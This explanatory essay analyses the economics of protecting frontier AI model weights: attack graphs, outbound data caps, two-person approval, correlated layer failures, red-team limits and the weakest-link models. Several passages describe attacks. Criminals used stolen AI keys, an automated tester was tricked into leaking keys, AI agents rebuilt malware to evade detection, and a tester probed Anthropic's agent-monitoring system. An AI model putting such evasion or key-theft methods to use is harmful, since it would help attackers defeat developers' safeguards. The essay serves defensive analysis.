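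A cheap route to a model without biological filters apparently went unused for eleven months. This supports the argument that attackers often fail to find or use a weak link, as with the bank customers who used their dog's name as a password. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because few people want biological weapons and even fewer would have known about the gap.

Criminals with more ordinary aims do use stolen access. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes intruders it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The intruders stole a victim's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They wanted a model's help with their break-ins, and the stolen key gave them that help at someone else's expense.

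### How closing other routes can endanger the weights

Attackers may also switch from outputs back to weights. According to the security blog, Anthropic wrote in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026) that it expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it verifies customers more strictly, retains more data on how they use its models and defends against distillation. Each of these measures makes it harder to get a model's abilities without its safeguards by other means, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

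The reasoning follows from a small change to the model of the thief. A thief who wants only the weights picks the cheapest route to them. An attacker after a capability picks the asset *a* with the largest net gain,

*Vₐ* − *Cₐ*,

where *Vₐ* is what the asset is worth to the attacker and *Cₐ* is the cost of the cheapest route to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker faces these choices:

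| Asset | Worth to the attacker | Cost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Outputs | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Research secrets | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Open-weight model | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The attacker distils the model from its outputs, although the weights are worth twice as much. If the developer raises the cost of distillation from 5 to 20, the net gain from outputs falls to 30 and the weights become the attacker's best choice, even though they are as hard to steal as before. To prevent this, the developer would have to raise the cost of stealing the weights above 65, and the attacker would then turn to the research secrets.

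A developer in this position faces the problem of tied routes again, this time with assets, and has to strengthen the protection of several assets together. However much the developer spends, it can't push the attacker's net gain below 30, because the attacker can always download the open-weight model.

Distillation can raise this limit. If a company distils a frontier model and publishes the result, people who could never have run their own campaign get much of the benefit for free, which is one of Anthropic's stated worries about distillation. The security blogger thinks the freely available GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though he offers no measurements. If he is right, most attackers have little reason to steal either model.

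A thief who switches to another route still gets the weights, but one who gives up on the weights and distils a model from the outputs gets something less valuable. Security can therefore help the defender even if it prevents no attack. In the example, making the weights less attractive than the outputs reduces the value of what the attacker takes from 100 to 50.

A defender may do better to leave a less harmful target easy to attack, an idea that did not fit a thief who wants only the weights but could apply to one who would settle for outputs. In principle, a developer could tolerate some distillation to keep attackers away from its weights. It makes more sense to strengthen the protection of both at the same time, because distillation is happening on a large scale and the developer would be accepting a certain loss for a chance of preventing a hypothetical theft.

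The example also assumes that one attacker can do all of these things. A company that distils needs accounts, proxies and money. To steal weights, it would need a foothold in the developer's systems, people who can exploit it, and a willingness to risk criminal charges instead of a ban. Some distillers will lack the skill or the nerve, as many burglars do when a job becomes harder. The agencies think that the Chinese government probably knows about the campaigns, but that does not mean it would steal weights for the companies if the campaigns failed. If it did, the companies would have help from a kind of attacker that Anthropic does not claim its current security standard can stop.

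### Switching or several routes at once

These cases are good evidence that distillers switch between routes to the same asset. Distillers replace banned accounts and move their requests when a developer blocks a pathway. However, much of what looks like switching is parallel use, in which a distiller adds a new pathway while still using its existing ones. Moonshot used several kinds of access in the same campaign, and the agencies say that companies spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection.

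There is much less evidence that attackers switch between assets. To show this, we would need a case where an attacker tried to steal the weights, or seriously considered it, and turned to outputs after finding the weights too well protected. Anthropic's account of the three campaigns describes no such case. Outputs were cheap from the start, so a company choosing by price would have distilled first, however well developers guarded their weights.

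A well-funded attacker may be able to pursue model outputs and research secrets at the same time, because the people who manage proxy accounts are not the people who recruit informants. The two assets can also be worth more together. Distillation works better for a company that already has a good model to train, and stolen research methods help to build one. In that case, protecting the research secrets makes the outputs less valuable to the attacker, whereas protecting one of two substitutes would make the other more valuable. A developer therefore can't assume that closing one route always leads to more attacks on the others.

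Anthropic's restrictions in the autumn of 2026 offer a chance to test whether attackers often switch assets. If they do, a steep fall in what distillers get from Claude should lead to more distillation of other developers' models, more approaches to researchers or more attempts to steal weights. Any one developer would see only part of this. The agencies recommend that developers, cloud providers and aggregators share information to catch campaigns spread over many services, and that information could also show where the distillers went.

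## When another control raises the cost of theft and when it does not

A thief who wants the weights, and will not settle for outputs or research secrets, still has to choose a route to them. How much another control raises the cost of theft depends mostly on which routes it covers.

| Where the control lies | What happens to the cost of theft |
| --- | --- |
| On the cheapest route alone | Rises, but no higher than the cost of the next route |
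| On a dearer route alone | Stays the same |
| On every route | Rises by as much as the control adds to each |
| On most routes, including the cheapest | Rises until a route that avoids the control is the cheapest |
| Behind a layer that fails for the same reason | Hardly changes |
| On a system that is itself a way in | May fall |

### Controls that many routes share

Security researchers often draw an attacker's options as an *attack graph*. Each point is something an attacker can take over, such as a password, a laptop or a server. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever holds the first can use it to attack the second, so an attacker's route is a path along the arrows. A *cut* is a set of arrows that includes at least one from every path to the target, and a *minimum cut* is a cut with the fewest arrows. When planning a budget, it makes more sense to look for the cut that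 is cheapest to harden, which may not be a minimum cut.

Suppose a developer's network has 30 entrances, and every route from them to the weights passes through one storage server. The developer could pay to harden all 30 entrances, though missing one would make the rest nearly useless, or pay once to harden the step from the server to the weights. A *shared control* is a control on a step that many or all routes have in common.

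The steps that many attack routes share tend to come late in a theft. There are many ways to get a foothold in a company, but fewer places where the weights are stored, and even fewer ways to move terabytes out of those places. Each extra copy of the weights adds routes that the developer has to block, so a developer with copies on five kinds of system may have to buy the same control five times.

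In the example of the four routes, first spending 1 on credentials raises the cost of theft to 3. Suppose the developer then buys a shared control for 5, which adds 4 to every route except the supplier's. Credentials and exploits now cost the thief 7, the insider route costs 9, and the supplier route still costs 10, so the cost of theft has risen from 3 to 7. Hardening the routes separately would have cost 10 for the same result.

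To get from 7 to 9, the developer has to harden credentials and exploits, which costs 3. The insider route is then tied with those two, and the last step, from 9 to 10, costs 3.5. The whole programme costs 12.5, compared with 21.5 without the shared control.

The same shared control is worth much less to a developer who buys it after hardening routes separately. If that hardening has raised the cost of theft to 8, the control raises it only to 10, because the thief can turn to the supplier at that cost. If the cost is already 10, the control adds nothing. A developer should therefore look for shared controls before paying to harden routes one by one.

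In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic lists ten notable controls that protect its weights, and most can be roughly matched to a route of attack. Four mainly counter the use of stolen credentials: hardware keys, a list of approved devices, hourly logins for privileged accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. A list of approved software counters hostile code on employees' devices. Dividing the network into segments slows an intruder who starts on a less sensitive system.

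The other four controls lie closer to the weights and affect many more routes. They are limits on outbound data, approval by a second employee, a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and central monitoring. Four controls on credentials aren't necessarily wasteful, since RAND scores even amateurs as having a fair chance with exposed credentials. But a fifth would be worth buying only if credentials were still among the cheapest routes for an attacker.

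### Limits on outbound data

A limit on outbound data depends less on how the thief got in than most controls do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model-generated text, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, whatever method they used.

The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the rate at which the thief can send it:

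*T* = *M*/*R*.

If a hypothetical 2-terabyte model were stored on servers limited to sending out 100 kilobytes per second in total, a thief who used the entire allowance would need about 231 days to send out the whole file. If responses to customers used four-fifths of the allowance, the thief would need more than three years.

If there is a 1 percent chance each day that somebody spots the theft, a thief who needs 231 days has about a 10 percent chance of finishing, while one who needs a quarter of that time has a 56 percent chance. The thief needs to take only the smallest useful copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that this copy can be far smaller than the stored file, so a limit based on file size alone is too loose.

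Anthropic called its own limits preliminary when it described them in May 2025. It expected them eventually to be low enough to make it very hard for a thief to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much else. Setting the limits had already forced the company to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, proposes a stricter version that keeps the weights in sealed-off parts of the network and uses hardware to cap how much data leaves them. The cap works even when nobody detects the attempted theft. It assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. The draft states that a developer needs other controls when the model is not much larger.

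The cap has drawbacks that a security budget may not show. Training one model across several sites requires moving large amounts of data between them, and under the draft standard, anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible.

A limit on outgoing data must also let customers' answers through. One remedy in the draft is to process outputs before they leave, for example by removing the model's written reasoning. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having the most capable model send very short answers to a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text. Ordinary text also compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can compress its answers and set a tighter limit without delaying them.

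An outbound limit has no effect on a thief who physically removes a storage device or finds a copy at a site without a limit.

### Two-person approval and confidential computing

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. One stolen account or one bribed engineer is therefore not enough for a thief to get the weights this way. Recruiting a second person costs more, and anyone the thief approaches might report it and expose the first recruit.

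The developer's approval system for access to the weights affects only thieves who have to ask for access. An intruder might get in without a request by exploiting a flaw in the software that guards the weights, and people who run the machines may be able to reach the weights without using the approval system.

*Confidential computing* addresses some of those routes. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the processor, where even the computer's operating system can't read it. A developer can then run its model on a cloud company's machines with less need to trust that company's staff. Before sending the weights, the developer can request cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and of the software it is running.

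According to Thiergart and colleagues, chips on sale in early 2026 did not meet the requirements of the highest level. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depended partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers did not promise protection against physical attack. New hardware features take years to develop, so a developer cannot buy this control at short notice.

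| Control | Routes it makes dearer | Routes that miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outbound data limit | Any that send the weights over the limited network | Physical removal, copies at sites without a limit |
| Two-person approval | One stolen account, one bribed or coerced employee | Software flaws that give access without a request, people who control the machines |
| Confidential computing | Cloud staff, intruders who control the host computer | Authorised users, makers of the chips and of the approved software |

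None of the three controls blocks every route to theft, but each leaves different routes open. For instance, a thief who steals a server avoids the outbound limit but may find only encrypted weights on it. Buying two of these controls can therefore give more protection than buying a stronger version of one.

### How people spend money on an attack graph

Even people who can see the whole graph often spend money in the wrong place. *MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 145 students, who each divided 24 units of defence among the arrows of two small attack graphs. The students played ten rounds on each graph and learned each time whether the attack had succeeded. They got $5 for taking part and another $7.50 for each graph on which they had stopped the attack in a randomly chosen round.

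In one graph, every path crossed a single arrow, and the best choice was to put all 24 units there, but only 27 percent of the students did so. The other graph had a cross-over arrow where the best choice was to spend nothing, and only 29 percent did so. Experience helped a little, raising average spending on the first graph's critical arrow by about one unit over the ten rounds.

Two biases could explain these choices. People like to spread money over all the options in front of them, as some investors do. They also tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, so the first bit of protection on an undefended step seems to achieve more than it does.

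A worked example shows the effect of the second bias. Suppose all routes share a first step and a last step, and between them the attacker takes one of two branches, each with two steps. The attacker gets past a step with probability *e*^(−*x*), where *x* is the money spent on it, so the chance of getting past all four steps on a route is *e* raised to minus the total spent along it. The attacker takes the route with the smallest total, so the chance of success again depends on a minimum of sums.

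A defender with a budget of 3 should spend it all on the first step, the last step or both, which cuts the attacker's chance of success to *e*^(−3), or 5 percent. In Abdallah and colleagues' model, a biased defender sees a probability *p* as exp[−(−ln *p*)^*α*], where *α* is 1 for an unbiased defender and lower for a more biased one. At *α* = 0.5, the defender spends 1 on each of the two shared steps and 0.25 on each of the four branch steps. Each route is then protected by only 2.5 of the budget, so the attacker's chance is 8.2 percent, although the defender believes it is 5 percent.

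Abdallah and colleagues also simulated larger systems, including a power grid, an online shop and an internet telephone service. With the most biased defenders, expected losses were 2.4 to 18.7 times as high as with the best allocation. With half of the defenders unbiased, average losses were 1.3 to 5.9 times as high. These multiples follow from the assumed formula for bias, and nobody has observed such losses at real companies. Students may also play differently from professionals, though nine of 13 studies comparing the two groups found no difference, according to a review the paper cites.

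The experiment gave the students a complete and accurate map, which no AI developer has. A defender who suspects the map is missing routes has a better reason to spread money around than the students did. Still, the result suggests that budgets giving every security team a similar share can underfund the few steps that all routes cross.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of getting past a layer. If a second layer is equally good and fails independently of the first, the chance of getting past both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. With *n* such layers it is 0.1^*n*. RAND's upper security levels rely on this multiplication, since SL4 calls for four independent layers and SL5 for eight.

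Now suppose there is also a 3 percent chance of a *common-cause failure*, one event or flaw that defeats every layer at once. The layers might run the same faulty software, for example, or one administrator's account might control them all. With *q* for the chance of this failure and *p* for the chance that a single layer fails for reasons of its own, the thief succeeds with probability

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*^*n*.

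| Layers | Fully independent | With a 3% common-cause failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 3.00% |

Adding layers cannot bring the total below 3 percent. A developer with two layers would gain more by halving the common cause than by buying a third layer, since halving it reduces the total to about 2.5 percent. The developer may not notice this, because a shared weakness is harder to see than a new layer.

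Engineers have studied this problem for decades in systems that must not fail. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that the probability methods used for those systems are also valid for security, and they examine what it means for security layers to be independent. They distinguish redundancy (having more than one defence) from diversity (having defences that differ from each other).

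Research on software reliability supplies a reason why layers can fail together even if they have no part in common. Some attacks are simply hard for any defence to stop. If *A* and *B* are the chances that each of two layers misses a particular attack, then over all attacks

P(both miss) = mean(*A*) × mean(*B*) + cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for one layer to stop are also hard for the other. Suppose each layer misses half of the attacks in one difficult fifth and stops the rest, so each misses 10 percent overall. If the difficult fifth is the same for both layers, and their misses within it are independent, together they miss 5 percent of all attacks, instead of the 1 percent they would miss if their misses were independent across all attacks. If the difficult fifths don't overlap, together they miss none.

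A thief who knows which fifth of attacks is difficult for both layers makes this worse by using only those attacks, and will get through 25 percent of the time. An average over all attacks, such as a vendor's detection rate, is therefore a poor measure of protection against a careful thief.

Diversity is the usual remedy. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, on every link between protected sites. The rule comes from America's National Security Agency and prevents a flaw in one company's product from exposing the traffic. Their draft leaves open whether even this would be enough on long-distance links against the most capable states. Products from different companies can still share a software library, a chip supplier or an administrator, so a developer has to check for these too.

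### Controls that make theft easier

After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make nuclear material less secure. Each additional guard might help a thief. Guards may become less watchful if they expect their colleagues to notice trouble. Managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

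The first of these effects can outweigh the benefit of more guards. In a made-up example, an outsider slips past each guard 10 percent of the time, and each guard has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal and letting the thief in. With one guard, a theft succeeds 10.9 percent of the time, and with two, about 3 percent. A third guard raises the chance slightly, to 3.1 percent, and a fourth raises it to almost 4 percent. By then outsiders hardly ever get through, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the guards.

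Adding guards can make theft easier because any one of them can let the thief in. With two-person approval, the second person can refuse access but cannot grant it alone. An AI developer therefore adds routes to the weights when it hires more administrators who can each unlock them, but adds layers of protection when it requires more administrators to agree. Sagan's point about watchfulness applies to both arrangements, since a second approver who assumes that the first has checked everything may approve any request.

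Attackers can also break in through security products. A firewall or a gateway for remote workers has to accept connections from the internet, and often has wide access to the network behind it. In Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, 22 percent of the break-ins that began with a software flaw came through such gateways and other devices at the edge of the network, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Companies completely fixed only about 54 percent of these flaws during the year, and half of the fixes took more than a month. In Mandiant's report for the same period, the four flaws that its investigators saw attackers exploit most often were all in security products.

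These figures are only shares. Break-ins that began with a software flaw made up about a fifth of Verizon's total, so edge devices were the way in for roughly 4 percent of the breaches. The figures also don't show how many attacks the same devices stopped, so they are not a reason to remove firewalls.

A security product can also give thieves a new route to the weights. Suppose a gateway adds 2 to the cost of every existing route, but a thief can break into the gateway itself and reach the weights from there at a cost of 4. Buying the gateway raises the cost of theft to 4 for a developer that starts at 3, but lowers it to 4 for one that starts at 7. A product that suits an ordinary company can therefore be a bad buy for a very well-protected one, unless the developer puts further layers behind it.

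Diversity has a similar drawback, because two different encryption devices need two sets of updates and two sets of skills. The draft SL5 standard builds on US government guidance, which warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings.

### The route that will not harden

A developer can buy good shared controls, keep its layers independent, avoid harmful products and still stop making progress. Suppose nothing it can buy makes the supplier route in the four-route example more expensive. The cost of theft then can't rise above 10. With the shared control, the developer reaches that limit after spending 12.5, and spending more on credentials, exploits or insiders doesn't make theft more expensive. The company may not notice this *plateau*, because each new control still works on its own route and each team can report progress.

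Cloud operators probably limit how far an AI developer's own controls can raise the cost of theft. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the security of a company's weights is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". Claude runs in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka reasons that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the thieves would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights. He estimated a chance of around 6 percent that any of the three would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year.

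Anthropic employees disputed this in replies to the post. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy head of security, wrote that Anthropic applies its protections to cloud environments without exception. A colleague argued that people at a cloud company who have access to the weights count as insiders, whom Anthropic's standard partly excludes. He or she also doubted that executives would approve such a theft. Habryka thought this definition could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. The colleague did not believe thousands of people at the partners had authorised access.

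The disagreement about the definition does not affect the plateau, because if cloud staff can reach the weights, the route exists whether or not a policy covers it. That route may not set the cost of theft, since a cloud company caught stealing from a customer could lose a great deal of business. But the route may be much cheaper for a state that recruits one of the company's technicians.

The plateau can also fall over time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects its model weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Any new provider could be the cheapest route to the weights.

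Coercing or recruiting staff is another possible route. A company can interview applicants, check references and watch for warning signs, but it lacks a government's powers to investigate people. Thiergart and colleagues call their five-tier staff vetting system the best a private company can feasibly do, and ask whether it is good enough without government help. Two-person approval makes this route harder, but a thief who can threaten one employee's family may be able to threaten another's.

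A developer also depends on suppliers that it can only partly inspect. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every protection that relies on the chip, including confidential computing. Buying from several manufacturers helps only where several exist. Data from outside sources is also hard to inspect fully, and an attacker can plant material in it to manipulate the developer's models. Thiergart and colleagues judge that the best available methods for detecting such material are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

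If hardening a route fails, a developer may still be able to remove it. It can stop hosting its most capable model with the weakest provider, delete copies it does not need, or reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. In the example, dropping the supplier would remove the ceiling of 10, and further spending on the other three routes would again raise the cost of theft. The developer would lose whatever business the supplier brought in, which could be a substantial part of its sales if the supplier is a large cloud company.

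### What a red team can and cannot measure

A *red team* is a group that attacks a company, with its permission, to find weaknesses. Most companies use one to list things to fix, but it can also provide evidence of a plateau. For that, the developer has to record whether the attack succeeded, which route the team used, and how much time, staff and tools it needed.

Suppose a team needs 20 working days to reach the weights through stolen credentials. The developer hardens that route, and the next team takes 45 days to get in through a supplier. The developer then spends heavily on its own network, but a third team still takes about 45 days using the same supplier. The last round of spending apparently did not make theft harder, and the routes the teams took suggest that this was because the supplier route remained open.

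The results are misleading if the rules of the exercise exclude a real attacker's cheapest route. A developer can't let testers threaten its employees, and usually can't authorise them to break into a cloud company or a chip maker. If the cheapest route runs through one of these, the team's costs will keep rising as the developer hardens everything else, and the developer will see steady improvement even though the real cost of theft hasn't changed.

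Testers can skip the forbidden step by starting with the access that a coerced engineer or a dishonest technician would have. The developer then measures the cost of the rest of the route, but must estimate the cost of the skipped step from other evidence, such as known cases of recruitment.

A developer can also see a plateau that isn't there. If the same testers return every year, they know the systems better each time and may need 45 days again even though a newcomer would now need 90. A team that always uses its favourite method will report the same route however long the alternatives would take. And if a team with a budget of 60 days fails, the developer learns only that the quickest route this team could find takes more than 60 days, while a state with its own stock of zero-days might need ten.

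Red teams can test only the systems that somebody thought to include. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors gained unauthorised use of a model through these platforms.

Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The attacker found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. That system does not guard the weights directly, but the same problem can arise with controls that do. If one person finds several unknown weaknesses in three weeks, there are probably more, and the developer cannot tell from the exercise how easy the easiest of them is to exploit.

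## Spending when attack costs are unknown or changing

If one tester can find several unknown weaknesses in three weeks, a developer probably doesn't know which route to its weights is cheapest to attack, so the rule of hardening that route first is hard to follow. Böhme and Moore's *iterated weakest link* model describes a defender in this position.

### The iterated weakest link, step by step

A defender owns an asset that earns money every round. It faces *n* threats, each corresponding to a route, and can block each threat with one defence. The defender knows the price of each defence but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. Before play begins, it ranks the threats from cheapest to most expensive by estimated attack cost and blocks the first *k*. The true costs differ from the estimates by random errors with standard deviation *σ*, so the twelfth threat on the list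 may be cheaper than the tenth.

The attacker knows the true costs. In each round it uses the cheapest threat the defender has left open, as long as the loot is worth more than the attack costs. The defender learns from the attack which link was weakest, and can then block that threat, accept the loss, or give up the business. If it keeps blocking, the attacker moves to the next cheapest threat each time until none is worth using. In one version, the defender also pays extra whenever it changes its defences after the start, as a company does when it has to rebuild a system already in use.

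In Böhme and Moore's main example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5 percent a round, and each successful attack takes $25,000. The defender faces 25 threats and expects the cheapest to cost the attacker $15,000 and each one after that $1,000 more. The published returns are consistent with a price of $1,000 a round for each defence, plus $100 for every pair in use because defences interfere with each other. A defender who knows the true costs pays $16,500 a round to block the 11 threats that cost up to $25,000, and nobody attacks.

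Now suppose the defender's estimates are slightly wrong and the game lasts 25 rounds, using invented true costs. The defender starts by blocking threats 1 to 9. Of the rest, only threats 10 and 12 are profitable for the attacker. Threat 10 really costs $24,600, and threat 12 costs $24,100, although the defender estimated $26,000. In the first round, the attacker makes $900 using threat 12, and the defender then blocks it. In the second round, the attacker makes $400 using threat 10, and the defender blocks that too. No attack is profitable in the remaining 23 rounds.

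The defender has spent $406,600 on defences and lost $50,000, a total of $456,600. Blocking the first 12 threats from the start would have prevented both attacks but cost $465,000. Blocking only the first 11, with no chance to add more, would have been much worse, because the attacker would have used threat 12 in every round and taken $625,000.

Waiting is therefore better in this run, but only by $8,400. If each of the two late defences had cost an extra $5,000 to install, buying 12 at the start would have been cheaper.

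### When waiting pays

Böhme and Moore compare a defender who can choose defences only once with one who can add more after each attack. The return is the loss prevented minus the security spending, as a percentage of that spending.

| Uncertainty (*σ*, in $1,000s) | One chance: defences | Rounds with an attack | Return | Can add later: defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
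| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | None | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | None | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

A defender with only one chance to buy defences buys a twelfth as insurance when there is a little uncertainty, but buys nothing when there is more, because a serious defence would cost more than it saves. At *σ* = 4, blocking 14 threats costs $23,100 a round and saves only about $16,100 on average, since there is still about a 36 percent chance that one of the other 11 is worth using. A fifteenth defence would raise the cost above the $25,000 that the defender stands to lose.

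A defender that can add defences later has no reason to give up. It starts with fewer than it would need and adds the rest as attacks reveal where they are needed. At *σ* = 1, this defender suffers more attacks than one that must choose all its defences at the start, but it gets a much better return because it wastes less on blocking attacks that nobody would have tried. Böhme and Moore suggest that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of sensible spending. They also warn that their model includes only the defender's own losses, so the best strategy for a company may be bad for everyone else.

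Extra costs for late changes push the other way. At moderate uncertainty, they lead the defender to buy more in advance.

### Reviews and tests in place of attacks

In the invented run, a defender who knew the true costs would have blocked the right 11 threats from the start and spent $412,500. Waiting cost $44,100 more, so any test that revealed the true costs for less than that would have been worth buying.

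Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, extend the model to the period before a system goes into use. The defender can pay for design reviews, and then for security tests of the finished code. Both reduce the defender's uncertainty and make the remaining attacks more expensive by removing weaknesses. Fixing an error in the phase that introduced it costs a hundredth as much as fixing it after launch.

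They assume that a review is 60 percent effective and costs three times as much as a test, which is 30 percent effective. Their baseline differs from the earlier table's, so these returns can be compared only with each other.

| Work before launch | Return | Defences in place at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, attack costs very uncertain | 25.1% | 0 |
| None, attack costs known | 33.5% | 11 |
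| 1 review, 1 test | 34.5% | 5 |
| 1 review, 5 tests | 39.4% | 4 |
| 5 reviews, 1 test | 40.6% | 4 |
| 8 reviews, 24 tests | 44.6% | 3 |
| 25 reviews, 25 tests | 42.6% | 3 |

Perfect knowledge alone raises the return by 8.4 points. Eight reviews and 24 tests raise it by another 11.1 points, because they also widen the gap in attack cost between one threat and the next from $1,000 to about $3,600. Only three threats then cost the attacker less than $25,000, and the defender needs to block only those. With 25 reviews and 25 tests, the extra work costs more than it saves.

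These numbers are more useful for illustrating the argument than for deciding how many reviews to buy. Heitzenrater and colleagues took the effectiveness figures from studies of ordinary software errors and assumed that every fix is correct. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in finding and fixing software flaws, cites a study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw. The extension also describes a company building one new system from scratch, whereas an AI developer has old systems and outside suppliers. Code reviews also can't reveal how much it would cost to bribe an engineer.

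### A theft that nobody notices

According to Heitzenrater and colleagues, spending little in advance can be rational only if the defender can respond later, is unsure which attacks are easiest, can survive a successful attack, and can change its defences cheaply. A developer guarding model weights is certainly unsure which attacks are easiest, but it is doubtful that the other conditions hold.

A defender has to notice an attack to respond to it. Card fraud appears on a bank statement, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place. A developer that misses the copying learns nothing about its weakest link, and the thief can use the same route to steal the next model.

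Losing the weights is also much harder to bear than the losses in Böhme and Moore's model, where the attacker takes 2.5 percent of the asset each time. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole AI model at once and keeps it. In the invented run, waiting no longer saves the defender money once an attack causes a loss of more than $29,200, only a little above the $25,000 in the example. Some defences, such as new security features in chips, also take years to add.

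So waiting for a theft to reveal the cheapest route makes little sense for weights. Giving up under uncertainty can also be a mistake when an attack costs the defender much more than the attacker gains. Suppose *σ* is 4 and the defender has one chance, but each attack now costs the defender $100,000 while the attacker still gains only $25,000. By the same arithmetic as before, the best choice changes from no defences to 18, which cost $33,300 a round and leave less than a 5 percent chance that an attack pays.

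Information about weak routes remains valuable, and probably becomes more so. A red team can show a developer its weak routes without the loss a real theft would cause. Break-ins at other companies and failed attempts on the developer's own systems can also reveal some of them. Monitoring has value beyond the thefts it stops, because a developer can learn only from the attempts it sees.

Waiting may still be reasonable for the early steps of an attack route. If an intruder takes over an employee's laptop and gets no further, the loss is small, visible and repairable, much as in the model. A developer could reasonably fix some of these weaknesses as they appear and spend in advance on the last steps before the weights, where a breach may not be repairable.

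### What AI has done to the price of an attack

Böhme and Moore assume that attack costs are uncertain but stay the same from round to round. In 2026, actual attack costs were changing, and the clearest figures come from Anthropic's own researchers. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described tests of the company's new AI model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. A thousand attempts to find flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. In another test, the model took half a day and under $1,000 to turn a known Linux flaw into a working attack that gives an ordinary user full control of a computer.

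Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while the previous model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred tries. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a system remotely and had one the next morning.

These prices aren't comparable with the $500,000 that RAND cited for a Chrome flaw, because they buy different things. Crashing a server, for example, doesn't let an attacker steal anything from it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that cheaper discovery does not reduce the price of a finished attack to the cost of running a model, since buyers also pay for stealth, reliability and timing. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because the system's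 layers of defence blocked it.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that mainly make an attack tedious from those that are hard barriers. This matters when choosing layers, because a model that can do tedious work makes the first kind much weaker. A cap on outbound data is a hard barrier, since a thief with a thousand AI agents still has to send the weights through the same cap. A list of known malware is closer to the first kind. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rebuild it until they no longer did. Getting around a new detection rule used to take such a group days or weeks of skilled work.

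The September report that describes this group has other cases of skilled labour becoming cheap. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used an automated search for flaws in network equipment to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Another criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. This attacker also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model. All of them failed, but this is a rare documented example of someone trying one route after another to reach one developer's model. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

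Public records suggest a slower change. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly disclosed software flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. But among flaws that attackers are known to have used soon after disclosure, the median delay before an official US list recorded the attacks stayed between two and five days every year from 2022 to 2026. The 2026 figure covers only flaws disclosed by mid-July, so it would miss a change in the autumn. It is also weak evidence about zero-days whose use nobody has detected, which a patient thief of weights would prefer.

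### How a balanced defence comes undone

AI is unlikely to make every attack route cheaper by the same percentage, so it could change the routes' order by cost as well as making theft cheaper overall. Finding flaws, writing malware and sorting through stolen passwords mostly take skilled labour, which AI can supply. AI may help a thief find an employee with debts, but the thief still has to pay the employee, and stealing a server still requires someone to carry it away.

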